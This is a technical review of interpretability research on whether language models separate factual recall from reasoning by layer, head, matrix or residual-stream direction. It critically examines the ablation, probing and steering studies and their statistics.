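The head-by-head results for the distilled model are weak. The largest accuracy losses from removing one head were about 0.03 in layer 12, 0.015 in layer 18 and 0.008 in layer 30. GSM8K's test set contains 1,319 problems, so a score of 70% has a standard error of about 0.013. A loss of 0.008 could easily be chance, especially when it is the largest of 32. All three losses are also much smaller than the 0.6 loss from removing single heads in Qwen3-8B, so the search for "reasoning heads" gave very different results in the two models.

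Song and colleagues also swapped the matrix in each layer that converts the attention heads' results into an addition to the residual stream between the original and the distilled LLaMA. Putting the original matrix into a single layer of the distilled model lowered its GSM8K accuracy by up to 0.06, mostly in early and middle layers. When they replaced the matrices of more and more layers, the first few replacements lowered accuracy by up to 0.4. They conclude that the distilled model's reasoning depends on the lower and middle layers. But each model's layers had adapted to each other during training, so some of the loss may come from mismatched parts.

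### Self-repair

When a component is removed, later ones sometimes make up for part of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported this self-repair between attention layers during factual recall. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it in models of various families and sizes when single heads were removed. The repair was incomplete and varied widely between prompts, and it sometimes overshot the original effect.

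*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a removal test can miss much of what the removed heads do. In GPT-2 small, three heads normally copy the right name to the output in the sentences about John and Mary. Removing all three lowered the logit difference between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

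Removing heads one at a time would make both the main heads and their backups look unimportant, because the main heads have substitutes and the backups do little while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each head from the intact model, measure it again after removing the main heads, and look for heads whose effect grows. This identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

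Self-repair can also make an upper layer appear more important than a lower one that contributes equally in normal operation. Only layers above a removed one can respond to the change, so a lower layer has many potential substitutes and the last layer has none. The amount of repair varies between prompts, so a layer can seem to specialise in reasoning because the model compensates for its removal better on recall prompts.

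Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that these components switch on in response to damage. They studied single neurons and similarly small units in four models that judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two units carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal λ in these core units from its normal value of 1 through 0, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, to −1, its value for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the correct verdict, and found that this contribution roughly followed a straight line:

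E(λ) = own + γλ

For example, a unit with own = 1 and γ = −3 would lower the margin of the correct verdict by 2 in the intact model and raise it by 1 when the core signal disappears. The unit follows the same rule in both cases. Removing the core signal only removes its negative effect on the unit's contribution, although the change can look like compensation. Of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core signal.

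If this is right, an ablation's effect depends on how far it shifts the signal. Suppose a core neuron has a value of 5 for a true statement and −5 for its false counterpart. Setting it to zero removes the difference between the two, so λ = 0. If the values are 5 and 4, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −9, which pushes the model far past the opposite verdict. The same ablation would therefore be mild for one prompt and extreme for another. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, with the verdict at a single token, so we don't yet know whether the rule holds for whole layers or longer answers.

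But whole layers do interact closely with their neighbours. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the two additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated). The next layer also adjusted its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output.

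Removing one layer therefore also disturbs the contribution of another. If layer 15 normally cancels part of what layer 14 writes, removing layer 15 lets the uncorrected material pass to later layers and may cause errors that a researcher mapping the layers would attribute to the loss of an ability in layer 15. Patrawala and colleagues found the effect mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, so it could distort the results for Llama's layers 15 and 18 more than those for Qwen's layer 23. They did not find it in GPT-2, the model with the best-documented backup heads, so mutual correction and self-repair are probably separate problems.

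### Redundancy in the upper layers

Layers can also be redundant without any repair. Suppose two layers each independently supply a fact with probability 0.9. The intact model gets the fact right 99% of the time. Removing either layer lowers this to 90%, and removing both lowers it to zero. A map based on single removals would show a loss of 9 points at each layer, so neither would seem to matter much.

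The results for lookup and trivia may be flat because many layers share each ability. Removing one layer at a time would then show no critical layer, even if the model depends on those layers as a group. Wu and colleagues had to mask about 50 retrieval heads to disrupt copying, and a single layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B contains only 32 heads of all kinds. Similarly, the experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL disabled about ten adjacent layers at a time.

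Upper layers are considered especially redundant because models often keep most of their multiple-choice scores when several of them are removed. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show that this depends on the test. As they removed more layers from Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on the 2024 AIME contest was close to zero once 10% of the layers were gone. In a related 7-billion-parameter model, removing one layer was enough to make it repeat itself endlessly, for example by restating that 17 divides a certain number.

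This comparison has the same weakness as the one between lookup and GSM8K. The researchers scored MMLU by likelihood, using a standard program's default settings, whereas the AIME problems required thousands of tokens of written reasoning. The comparison shows that the removed layers contributed to long answers, but not whether they mattered because those answers required reasoning.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the difference. In its experiments with Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K, skipping a single layer in the upper half clearly changed the prediction for the current token but had little effect on the predictions for later ones. The upper half seems to refine the choice of the next word and do little to prepare results that the model uses at later tokens. A model can often still rank four options without this refinement, but a long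 solution needs it at every token, so damage to it would look like a loss of reasoning.

Removing layers in pairs would expose some of this redundancy. Nepal and colleagues needed 4 to 11 hours on one GPU to test a model with each layer removed in turn. Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers form 378 pairs, so testing every pair would take roughly 54 to 149 hours at the same rate. That is feasible, but it would still miss abilities that three or more layers share.

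## Do recall prompts and reasoning prompts use different parts of the same model?

Nepal and colleagues found layers whose removal hurt mathematics far more than recall, but none whose removal did the reverse. Another approach is to compare an intact model's internal activity on recall and reasoning prompts. Fartale and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Fartale's team concludes that recall and reasoning rely on partly separate circuits. Wang's team used far more questions and stricter controls, and claims only that some internal patterns correlate with the type of benchmark.

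| | Fartale and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 60 questions | 24 benchmarks with 120 to 30,000 questions each |
| Where they measured | Last token of the prompt | Last token of the prompt, and during the answer |
| Control for prompt length | None, but they describe the prompts as equally long | Statistical adjustment |
| Control for prompt ending | None | Same ending added to every prompt |
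| Components disabled | Layers, heads and neurons (revised version) | None |
| Conclusion | Partly separate circuits | Association only |

A model's internal activity will differ between almost any two sets of prompts, so it is hard to show that a difference comes from the contrast between recall and reasoning rather than from the prompts' length, wording or ending.

### Sixty prompts, 583 specialised heads

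Fartale and colleagues compared 30 recall prompts with 30 reasoning prompts. For each of the model's 784 attention heads, they calculated five measures: entropy, the largest single weight, "focus", "spread" and the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally a head distributes its weight. They tested each measure with the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all 60 values and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They also calculated the effect size

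d = (mean for recall − mean for reasoning) / standard deviation within the groups

A head counted as specialised if at least three measures differed significantly and by at least one standard deviation. By this standard, 583 heads (74%) were specialised: 239 for recall, 219 for reasoning and 125 "mixed".

The five measures all describe how concentrated a head's attention is, so a single difference can easily change three of them. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly over 7 tokens, its largest weight is 0.14. If it spreads its attention evenly over 19 tokens, its largest weight is 0.05 and its entropy is higher.

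The effect sizes are also suspiciously large. They range from 2.8 to 13.8, with an average of 6.83, so in a typical specialised head the two groups of prompts do not overlap. Differences in prompt length could produce such values. Suppose a head always gives half its weight to the first token and spreads the rest evenly. Its entropy is 1.59 nats for a prompt of 7 tokens and 2.14 nats for one of 19. If the entropy varies by only 0.08 within each group, because all the prompts in a group follow one template, then the absolute value of d is 0.55 / 0.08, or 6.9. This head would count as strongly specialised although it treats both kinds of prompt the same way.

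The results for individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward blocks, have the same problem. Of 530,432 neurons, 163,058 (30.74%) differed significantly between the two kinds of prompt, by more than one standard deviation. In layer 4, 62.59% did. The researchers required p < 0.0001 after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each neuron needed a p-value below about 2 in 10 billion. By the usual approximation, a neuron passes only if the same kind of prompt ranks higher in about 98% of the 900 possible pairings of a recall prompt with a reasoning prompt.

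Nearly a third of the neurons passed such a test, which shows that the two sets of prompts differ in some very consistent way. A low p-value rules out chance, but it cannot distinguish an effect of reasoning from an effect of length.

Cross-validation does not help here either. The researchers found that the 50 most selective neurons all kept their preference in five subsets of the data. But they had selected these neurons for the strength of that preference, using the same prompts that the subsets came from.

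### What the two kinds of prompt have in common

To make the synthetic prompts, a language model generated triples of a country, its capital and its continent, and a program turned each triple into two questions. For France, the first is "What is the capital of France?" The second states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Fartale and colleagues write that the pairs have "matched surface forms" and equal syntactic length, but in this example the second question is more than twice as long as the first.

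The second question also contains its own answer, so the comparison may be between recall and copying. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes reasoning from memorisation and comprehension, two weaker abilities that can also produce correct answers. By that distinction, the question about Paris mainly tests comprehension. The questions also differ in that one asks for a city and the other for a continent, which is easier to guess because there are only a few.

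The revised version of the study describes a second source of reasoning prompts, puzzles in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad. In its example, the model sees seven Chickasaw sentences with English translations and has to work out the grammar to translate three new sentences. Chickasaw is rare enough that the model is unlikely to recall the answers, so this is a much better reasoning task than the question about Paris. But it is a worse comparison with "What is the capital of France?", because the prompts now also differ in language and differ even more in length.

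It is unclear how much the puzzles contributed to the results. The first version describes the data as geography-based facts with simple two-step reasoning. The revision still has 60 prompts but does not specify how many are puzzles, and its tables of specialised layers and heads are identical to the first version's. Either the first version left the puzzles out of its description, or the tables come from the geography questions alone.

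The statistical threshold for heads, corrected for multiple tests, also changed from 0.0001 in the first version to 0.01 in the revision, but both versions report 583 heads. The effect sizes are large enough that a looser threshold might not add any heads, but the revision does not mention the change.

### The text and the table disagree

Fartale and colleagues describe the model as having early layers for recall, mixed middle layers, and late layers for reasoning. But their list of the 18 layers whose labels stayed the same across subsets of the data doesn't match this description.

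| Layers | Description in the text | Stable recall labels | Stable reasoning labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Recall | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2 |
| 7–16 | Mixed | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | None |
| 17–27 | Reasoning | 17, 19, 25 | 18 |

Of the 11 layers that supposedly concentrate reasoning, only one has a stable reasoning label, while three have stable recall labels. The other two layers with stable reasoning labels are near the bottom of the model. The revision also reports clusters of neurons selective for recall around layer 4 and for reasoning around layer 22. These clusters would fit the text better, but layer 22 has no stable label of either kind.

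Prompt length might explain why recall labels dominate. The revision characterises recall layers partly by their lower attention entropy, and short prompts reduce the maximum possible entropy in every layer. The labels rest on several statistics, so prompt length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But labelling 15 of 18 layers as recall gives little support to the claim that recall happens in the lower layers.

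### From inconclusive to a clean double dissociation

The two versions differ most in what they claim about causes. The first version, from October 2025, reports selective losses in its abstract, but its conclusion calls the ablations inconclusive. Its stated limitations include technical constraints on disabling heads, and it leaves systematic ablation and patching to future work.

The revision drops these reservations and reports the following changes in accuracy:

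| Components disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall circuit | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning circuit | −3% | −14% |
| Random control of equal size | −2% | −2% |

This is the double dissociation that the common claim requires, and adding a random control was an improvement. Fartale and colleagues may simply have solved the technical problems and run the experiments that the first version lacked, in which case the stronger claim in the later version is no reason for suspicion.

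However, the revision leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge the table. It does not identify the disabled components or give their number. It describes them as "zeroed or replaced" without specifying which method produced which figure or what the replacement values were. It also omits the intact model's accuracy, the rule for marking answers, the number of random controls, and whether the same 60 prompts were used both to select the components and to test them.

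The number of disabled components matters because the method is hard to believe if taken literally. The revision describes disabling the recall-specialised layers, heads and neurons, and its table lists 15 such layers. When Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from a Qwen model of the same size, its score on school mathematics fell to 2.1%. Zeroing 15 of 28 layers could hardly reduce a model's reasoning performance by only 2%, and a random control of that size would do just as much damage. The researchers must have disabled a much smaller set, and choosing a different one might have changed the result.

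It is also unclear how many models were tested. The first abstract names two model families, and the second names three (Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral) and reports a "consistent pattern" across them, but the methods describe only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first version states that all its experiments used this model, and the revision ends with a plan to extend the work to LLaMA and Mistral. Until results for other models appear, the evidence covers one model. Fartale and colleagues say their data and code are public, so other researchers may be able to settle some of these questions.

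### How much can 30 questions show?

With 30 questions of each kind, one answer changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, so a loss of 15 points would be 4.5 answers and a loss of 2 points would be 0.6 of an answer. A single run on 30 questions can't produce these figures. Some of them could be relative losses, since 4 is 15% of 27 correct answers. But the smallest relative loss is 1 in 30, or 3.3%, so the 2% figures must come from averaging several interventions or from other questions.

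Suppose disabling the recall circuit changed five of the 30 answers, all from right to wrong. An exact paired test looks only at answers that changed. If the ablation had no real effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that all five go the same way is

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

This misses the usual threshold of 0.05. With four changes, p is 0.125, and p falls below the threshold only with six changes, or 20% of the questions. A loss in recall after one intervention and a loss in reasoning after the other are stronger evidence together than either is alone, but each loss rests on four or five answers.

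The revision attaches error bars to the two main losses, 15% ± 3% and 14% ± 4%, but does not explain how they arise. The model ran at temperature 0, a setting at which it always chooses the most probable token, so repeating the same run should give the same answers. The error bars do not reflect the small number of questions either. For a loss of 15% on 30 questions, the standard error is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 30) = 0.065

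or 6.5 points, about twice the reported figure. They might describe variation between subsets of the data or between several selections of components.

A double dissociation also depends on showing that each ablation leaves one ability intact, which takes more data than showing that it damages the other. If an ablation changed none of the answers to 30 reasoning questions, the true loss could still be nearly 10%, because a loss of that size would leave all 30 answers unchanged 5% of the time. An experiment this small cannot distinguish an ability that the ablation spared from one that it damaged somewhat less than the other.

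### Twenty-four benchmarks and the last token

Before measuring anything, Wang and colleagues sorted whole benchmarks by what most of their questions require, placing 8 in a knowledge group and 16 in a reasoning group. They stress that these labels describe tendencies. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, QASC is in the knowledge group, although the paper describes it as a test of combining facts over several steps.

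The labels seem to capture a real difference in how models perform. Telling models to reason in writing raised the average reasoning score of 14 of 16 models, and the median change was 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. It raised the knowledge score of only 9 models, and the median change was 0.001.

For the internal measurements, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the questions without added instructions and recorded attention entropy and activation sparsity at the last token of each prompt. The benchmarks differed most visibly in the sparsity of the lower layers, but these differences did not follow the two groups. LogiQA (logic), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and PIQA (everyday physics) had the highest values, and the mathematics benchmarks were in the middle. The benchmarks with the lowest values came from both groups and included SciQ (science) and SIQA (social situations).

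Benchmarks with longer prompts tended to have higher sparsity in layers 0 to 3, with a rank correlation of 0.43. But adjusting for length barely changed the order of the benchmarks, so those with longer prompts must have differed in some other way. The share of tokens containing digits or mathematical symbols had almost no correlation with sparsity (−0.09).

The ending of the prompt mattered far more. In the lower layers, the state at the last token still contains mostly information about that token, because few attention heads have added information from other tokens. A benchmark whose questions end in a question mark can therefore differ from one whose questions end in a full stop or a number, regardless of what the questions require. This probably explains why the benchmarks became more alike, and their order changed so much, when all prompts ended in "Answer:".

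The knowledge and reasoning groups did not differ significantly in lower-layer sparsity before the change (p = 0.19) or after it (p = 0.21). With 8 benchmarks in one group and 16 in the other, the test would detect a difference only if one group had the higher value in at least about three quarters of the 128 possible pairs. A weaker difference could exist, but these figures do not support a recall stage in the lower layers.

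These controls do not rule out the same problems in Fartale and colleagues' measurements. The adjustment for length applied to sparsity in four layers, but maximum entropy rises with prompt length by definition. The two sample questions about France both end in a question mark, so the last token is probably a smaller problem for them than length.

Wang and colleagues also recorded entropy while the model wrote its answers to SciQ, MathQA and LogiQA. In layers 3 and 22, entropy fluctuated more during wrong answers than during right ones on all three benchmarks. On SciQ, when a wrong answer and a right answer were paired at random, entropy fluctuated more during the wrong one in about 71% of pairs for layer 3 and 73% for layer 22. Because the pattern was the same for knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, it doesn't show which layers recall and which reason.

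### Can a probe find the answer in advance?

Linear probes for the correct option show the clearest contrast between the two groups. They were more accurate on SciQ and BioMixQA (biomedical questions) than on LogiQA and MathQA. The best probes for Llama3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B reached accuracies of 0.29 to 0.34 on LogiQA and MathQA, where always choosing the most common option gives 0.28 and 0.24, respectively. In Qwen, accuracy on these two benchmarks began to rise around layer 20 and reached 0.46 on LogiQA and 0.35 on MathQA.

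In Qwen, though, the contrast depends heavily on SciQ. The best probe's margin over the baseline was only 4 points larger on BioMixQA than on LogiQA. BioMixQA has 306 questions and LogiQA has 651, so this gap is about as large as its standard error.

The probe results may reflect question difficulty more than task type. In ordinary tests without an instruction to reason, Qwen answered 95% of SciQ questions correctly but only 40% of BioMixQA questions. A probe is unlikely to find the right answer in a model's state if the model has not learned it. On MathQA, Llama3.1-8B chose the right option 54% of the time, far more often than the probe did, perhaps because the model computes the answer as it generates text.

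The two groups of benchmarks originally had different instructions. The template for knowledge questions contained only a request for a letter. The template for reasoning questions included an instruction to put thinking in a marked section, but the prompt then supplied that section empty and went straight to the request for the letter. Wang and colleagues also ran all four benchmarks with both templates. The model attended more to the instructions with the reasoning template, but its attention to the question and the options barely changed, and the contrast between the benchmarks remained.

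This control rules out the template as the full explanation, but the questions still differ. The researchers also added either the correct answer or a wrong one to each question and compared the model's states. The states were more alike on LogiQA and MathQA than on SciQ and BioMixQA. This difference may have little to do with reasoning. Wrong answers to factual questions often name a different thing, such as "oxygen" instead of "iron", while wrong answers to mathematics questions may differ from the right one by a digit.

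Wang and colleagues mention this explanation themselves. They acknowledge that prompt format, the meaning of the answers and the choice of wrong options may all contribute to the differences. They did not disable or patch any components, and they describe their results as "diagnostic associations rather than causal mechanisms".

### Taking the right answer away

We can't tell from a benchmark's label whether a model worked out an answer or recognised it among the options. To test which it had done, Wang and colleagues changed the options in SciQ and MathQA. In one version, they replaced the correct option with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. In the other, they kept the correct option and added "none of the above" as another wrong one.

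The experiment covered six models with and without written reasoning, which gave 24 comparisons for each change to the answer options. Removing the correct option lowered accuracy significantly in all 24, with a median loss of 34.6 points. Adding a wrong option lowered it significantly in only 3, with a median loss of 1.2 points. On MathQA, written reasoning made Qwen2.5 and OLMo-3 more robust, but Llama3.1 still lost a lot of accuracy. On SciQ, all the models lost a lot of accuracy with or without written reasoning.

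Wang and colleagues infer that the models depend on seeing the original answer among the options. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that models avoid "none of the above". A model that never chose that option would get every question wrong in the first version and lose no accuracy in the second.

Earlier results suggest that this avoidance is real. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) made the same replacement in MMLU and in a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. On average, the models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 66% to 9% on the English MMLU questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model must have systematically avoided the right answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that options like "none of the others" are common in exams but rarely correct,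 which models could have learned in training.

The size of the loss is also a poor measure of reasoning. Llama-2-7B-Chat lost a smaller share of its accuracy than GPT-4o (27.5% versus 31%), but it fell from 40% to 29%, which is close to guessing, while GPT-4o fell from 84% to 58%. DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, which write out their reasoning before answering, still scored 60% and 65%. All these models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

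Researchers could separate avoidance from a failure to reason by comparing how often a model chooses "none of the above" when that answer is right and when it is wrong. A model that chooses it 40% of the time when it is right and 2% of the time when it is wrong tends to avoid the option but can clearly distinguish the two cases.

The test could also be useful for mapping layers, because removing the correct option adds work while leaving the question and most of the options unchanged. A model that has recalled the fact must still compare it with every remaining option and reject them all. The two versions would be far better matched than a question about a capital and a question about a continent. Wang and colleagues used them only to measure accuracy and did not look inside the models.

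### When the dataset is the label

If each ability is tested with a different dataset, even a perfectly accurate probe may be detecting the format of the questions rather than the ability. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which they took to represent deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation). Linear probes identified the type of reasoning with near-chance accuracy in the early layers and 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40.

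The separation this curve shows in the upper layers could be between datasets rather than types of reasoning. Every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC-Challenge and every abductive one from αNLI, so a probe that recognised only the dataset would score just as well. The αNLI questions also have two answer options instead of four.

Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to remove the part of the model's states that could be predicted from the dataset, the number of options and the response length. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance level, and they conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

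That conclusion goes too far. Suppose one number in the state averages 3 for deduction, 5 for induction and 7 for abduction. Since each type of reasoning has its own dataset, a regression on the dataset predicts these three averages exactly. Subtracting the predictions leaves an average of 0 for each type, so a linear probe can no longer distinguish them. The same would happen if the numbers reflected real differences in reasoning. The experiment shows that this design cannot separate format from reasoning, which is a serious problem for other studies that use it.

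They also pushed the model's states from one type of reasoning towards another. This restored accuracy in 40.0% of cases, compared with 31.7% for random directions, but 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well (p = 0.286). The test therefore gives no good evidence that the model uses the difference the probe found, though a comparison with only 20 random directions would miss a modest effect.

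Research on whether models recognise that someone is testing them has faced the same problem and found a better solution. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), probes reached almost 100% accuracy when all the test prompts looked like benchmark questions and all the ordinary prompts looked casual. The researchers then rewrote the prompts so that tests and ordinary requests each appeared in both benchmark and casual style. A probe trained on all four combinations cannot succeed by recognising the style. They also matched the distribution of prompt lengths and removed telltale endings such as "Answer:".

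### A fair comparison

The same approach could separate recall, copying and reasoning. An experimenter would write a short passage about several invented countries, giving each one's seat of government and currency, and put this passage before every question. The questions would come in four kinds:

| | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the model's weights | What is the currency of the country known as Kenya? | What is the currency of the country governed from Nairobi? |
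| Facts in the passage | What is the currency of the country known as Tarn? | What is the currency of the country governed from Velmora? |

All four questions have ten words and ask for a currency. If the names had the same number of tokens and the same word followed every question, the prompts would also match in length and ending. The passage mentions several currencies, so the model cannot answer by copying the only one mentioned. The experimenter would also have to drop questions that the model can answer by a shortcut, such as a direct association between Nairobi and the shilling.

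The rows differ in where the model gets the facts, so a layer that specialises in recall should matter more in the upper row than in the lower one, in both columns. The right-hand column adds a step, so a layer that specialises in combining facts should matter more there, in both rows. The lower row tests reasoning more cleanly, because the extra step in the upper row also requires a second recall.

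Comparing even well-matched prompts requires a baseline for how much any change of wording alters the model's states. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examined how an instruction to judge whether a statement is true affects the directions found by truth probes. It also tested two unrelated instructions with the same number of tokens, which changed the directions too, but by less. Without this baseline, the researchers might have attributed the whole change to the request to judge truth.

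The choice of which token to probe can change which layers seem to hold a piece of information. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used pairs of prompts that contained the same task and differed only in whether they presented it as a test or as real use. In five of six models, probes at the last token worked best in the middle or later layers. In Nemotron3-49B, they worked only in the first few layers and stayed near chance in the rest, so the researchers also averaged the probe's score over all the tokens of the prompt. A study that measured only the last token might have placed the same information in the first few layers of one model and the middle or later layers of another.

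After these observations, the experimenter would disable components. She should select them using half of the facts and test them on the other half, with different wording, to check that their effect isn't specific to one template. She should score the answers both by likelihood and by generation, because the scoring method can change which layers seem to matter.

Each selected set of components also needs to be compared with many random sets of the same size from the same layers. *Learning to Read Out* used 20 random draws for each of its controls and notes that the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048. The real result therefore has to beat all 20 draws to be significant at the 0.05 level. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 draws.

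Finally, the test needs more questions. With 300 of each kind instead of 30, the standard error of a 15-point loss falls from 6.5 points to 2.1. If an ablation changed none of the 300 answers to another kind of question, a loss of more than about 1% in that ability would be unlikely, and the experimenter could reasonably call the ability spared.

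## Is depth the right dividing line?

A model could separate recall from reasoning without putting them in different layers. Researchers have proposed at least four other dividing lines: the type of component, a single matrix within attention, a direction in the residual stream, and the curvature of the training loss. The researchers disagree about which abilities belong together, most clearly about arithmetic.

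### Feed-forward blocks versus attention

If feed-forward blocks work like key-value memories, they may store what a model learned in training while attention works with the prompt. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) studies how such a division develops. It contrasts two kinds of prediction. A "distributional association" depends only on the last token, such as predicting "the" after "to". "In-context reasoning" combines several tokens, as in the sentences about John and Mary, where the model must find the right name.

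They trained a two-layer transformer on artificial sequences of characters. One character, the trigger, was the same in all sequences, and each sequence had its own target character. Either the target or a fixed noise token followed every trigger, each with a probability of 0.5. Each sequence ended with the trigger, and the model had to predict the next token. It could learn the noise token as a fixed association, but it had to find the target after an earlier trigger in the same sequence.

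The trained model predicted the noise token about half the time, in line with the training data. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward block, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98. The block had stored the association with the noise token, while the attention block in the same layer attended to the targets and ignored the noise.

Their theory explains this through the speed of learning. In a simplified model with one attention part and one feed-forward part, all trainable weights start at zero. Let α be the share of noise, N the number of ordinary characters, and η the learning rate of each part. After the first training step, each part favours the noise token by about

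feed-forward: η(f) α

attention: η(v) α / N

Attention starts by averaging over the whole sequence, which dilutes the signal, so it needs many more sequences to learn the association reliably. Once the feed-forward part has learned the noise token, attention learns in the next step to favor targets over noise. But when Chen and colleagues left out the feed-forward blocks, attention learned both, so the division reflects which part learns an association first rather than what each part can learn.

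In real models, they trimmed feed-forward matrices with a 2023 method from Sharma and colleagues, which splits a matrix into simple components and keeps only the largest. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", trimming Pythia-1B lowered the probability of "the" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300.

On GSM8K, with one solved example in the prompt, trimming raised Phi-3's score from 56.0% to 66.1% and the scores of two Llama models by 1.4 and 1.0 points. With four or eight examples, all three models lost between 0.4 and 2.7 points. Trimming may therefore help a model recognise what kind of answer to give, as extra examples do, without improving its calculations.

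The main problem with using this work to separate recall from reasoning is its broad definition of reasoning. Chen and colleagues count "Madrid is located in Spain" as reasoning because the model has to combine the subject with the relation. Most other researchers would call it recall. Chen and colleagues distinguish stock phrases from everything else, which puts recall and reasoning in the same category.

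### One matrix in the attention part

Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, make a much narrower claim. They hypothesise that one of the four kinds of matrix in an attention part, the output projection, dominates a model's reasoning ability, while the other matrices mainly support conversation. The query and key matrices determine how much weight a head gives to each position, and the value matrix determines what information it takes from there. The output projection converts the heads' results into the vector that the attention part adds to the residual stream.

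They test this with four diagnostic tools, which they call stethoscopes. The first compares the weights of a base model with those of a version trained to reason. In models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the output projection had changed at least twice as much as any other kind of matrix. The comparison shows where training changed the weights, but not which changes improved reasoning. All the comparisons involve models trained to reason, so they don't rule out that the output projection also changes most when a model learns something else.

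The second tool moves matrices from the reasoning model into the base model. The 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved two of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME contest (6.7%). Transplanting the output projections raised this to six (20.0%), close to the reasoning model's 23.3%, while transplanting the other attention matrices or the feed-forward blocks lowered it to zero. At 7 billion parameters, transplanting the output projections made answers longer but did not notably improve the score.

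Shao and Wu attribute this failure to mismatched normalisation, although transplanting the normalisation weights as well did not help. They therefore turned to a third tool, which trains only selected parts of a model. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions. In every trained version they also updated the normalisation weights, the token vectors and the final matrix:

| Other parts trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
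|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| None | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| Output projections | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| All four attention matrices | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| Everything | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

Training the output projections was enough to match full training on AIME and come close on MATH-500, but it brought only a third of the gain on GPQA. The table has no results for training the feed-forward blocks, or another attention matrix, without the output projections, and this might produce similar gains. As with edits to facts, improving an ability by changing a component does not show that the ability resides there.

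The fourth tool disables each kind of matrix in layers 5 to 30 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B and rates the model's replies. Zeroing the query or key matrices made the model produce nonsense, but it could still converse sensibly with the output projections zeroed. Shao and Wu conclude that the output projection matters little for conversation.

This result has a simpler explanation. Zeroing the output projection removes everything attention contributes, including the effects of the query and key matrices. If the model can converse without that contribution, it does not need the query and key matrices in those layers either. Zeroing the query matrix instead makes every head give equal weight to all the positions it can attend to and add the resulting mixture to the residual stream. This unwanted addition probably causes the nonsense.

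Shao and Wu call these observations weaker than their others, since the ratings describe a single conversation. They also did not measure reasoning after disabling the matrices. The transplants and the selective training are interventions, so they show that changing output projections can improve answers to hard problems. But none of the four tools tests recall separately, so the results do not establish that reasoning depends on these matrices more than recall does.

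### A direction in the residual stream

A direction is a particular combination of the numbers in a layer's state. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that separates questions requiring reasoning from questions requiring memory. They averaged the states at the last token of each group and subtracted:

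r(l) = mean state for reasoning questions − mean state for memory questions

They then steered four models by adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at one layer:

h′(l) = h(l) + α r(l)

A positive α pushes the state towards reasoning, and a negative one towards memory. The researchers used positive values for reasoning questions and negative values for memory questions, and chose the size of α on separate validation questions. Accuracy, in percent, changed as follows:

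| Model | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA (facts) | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
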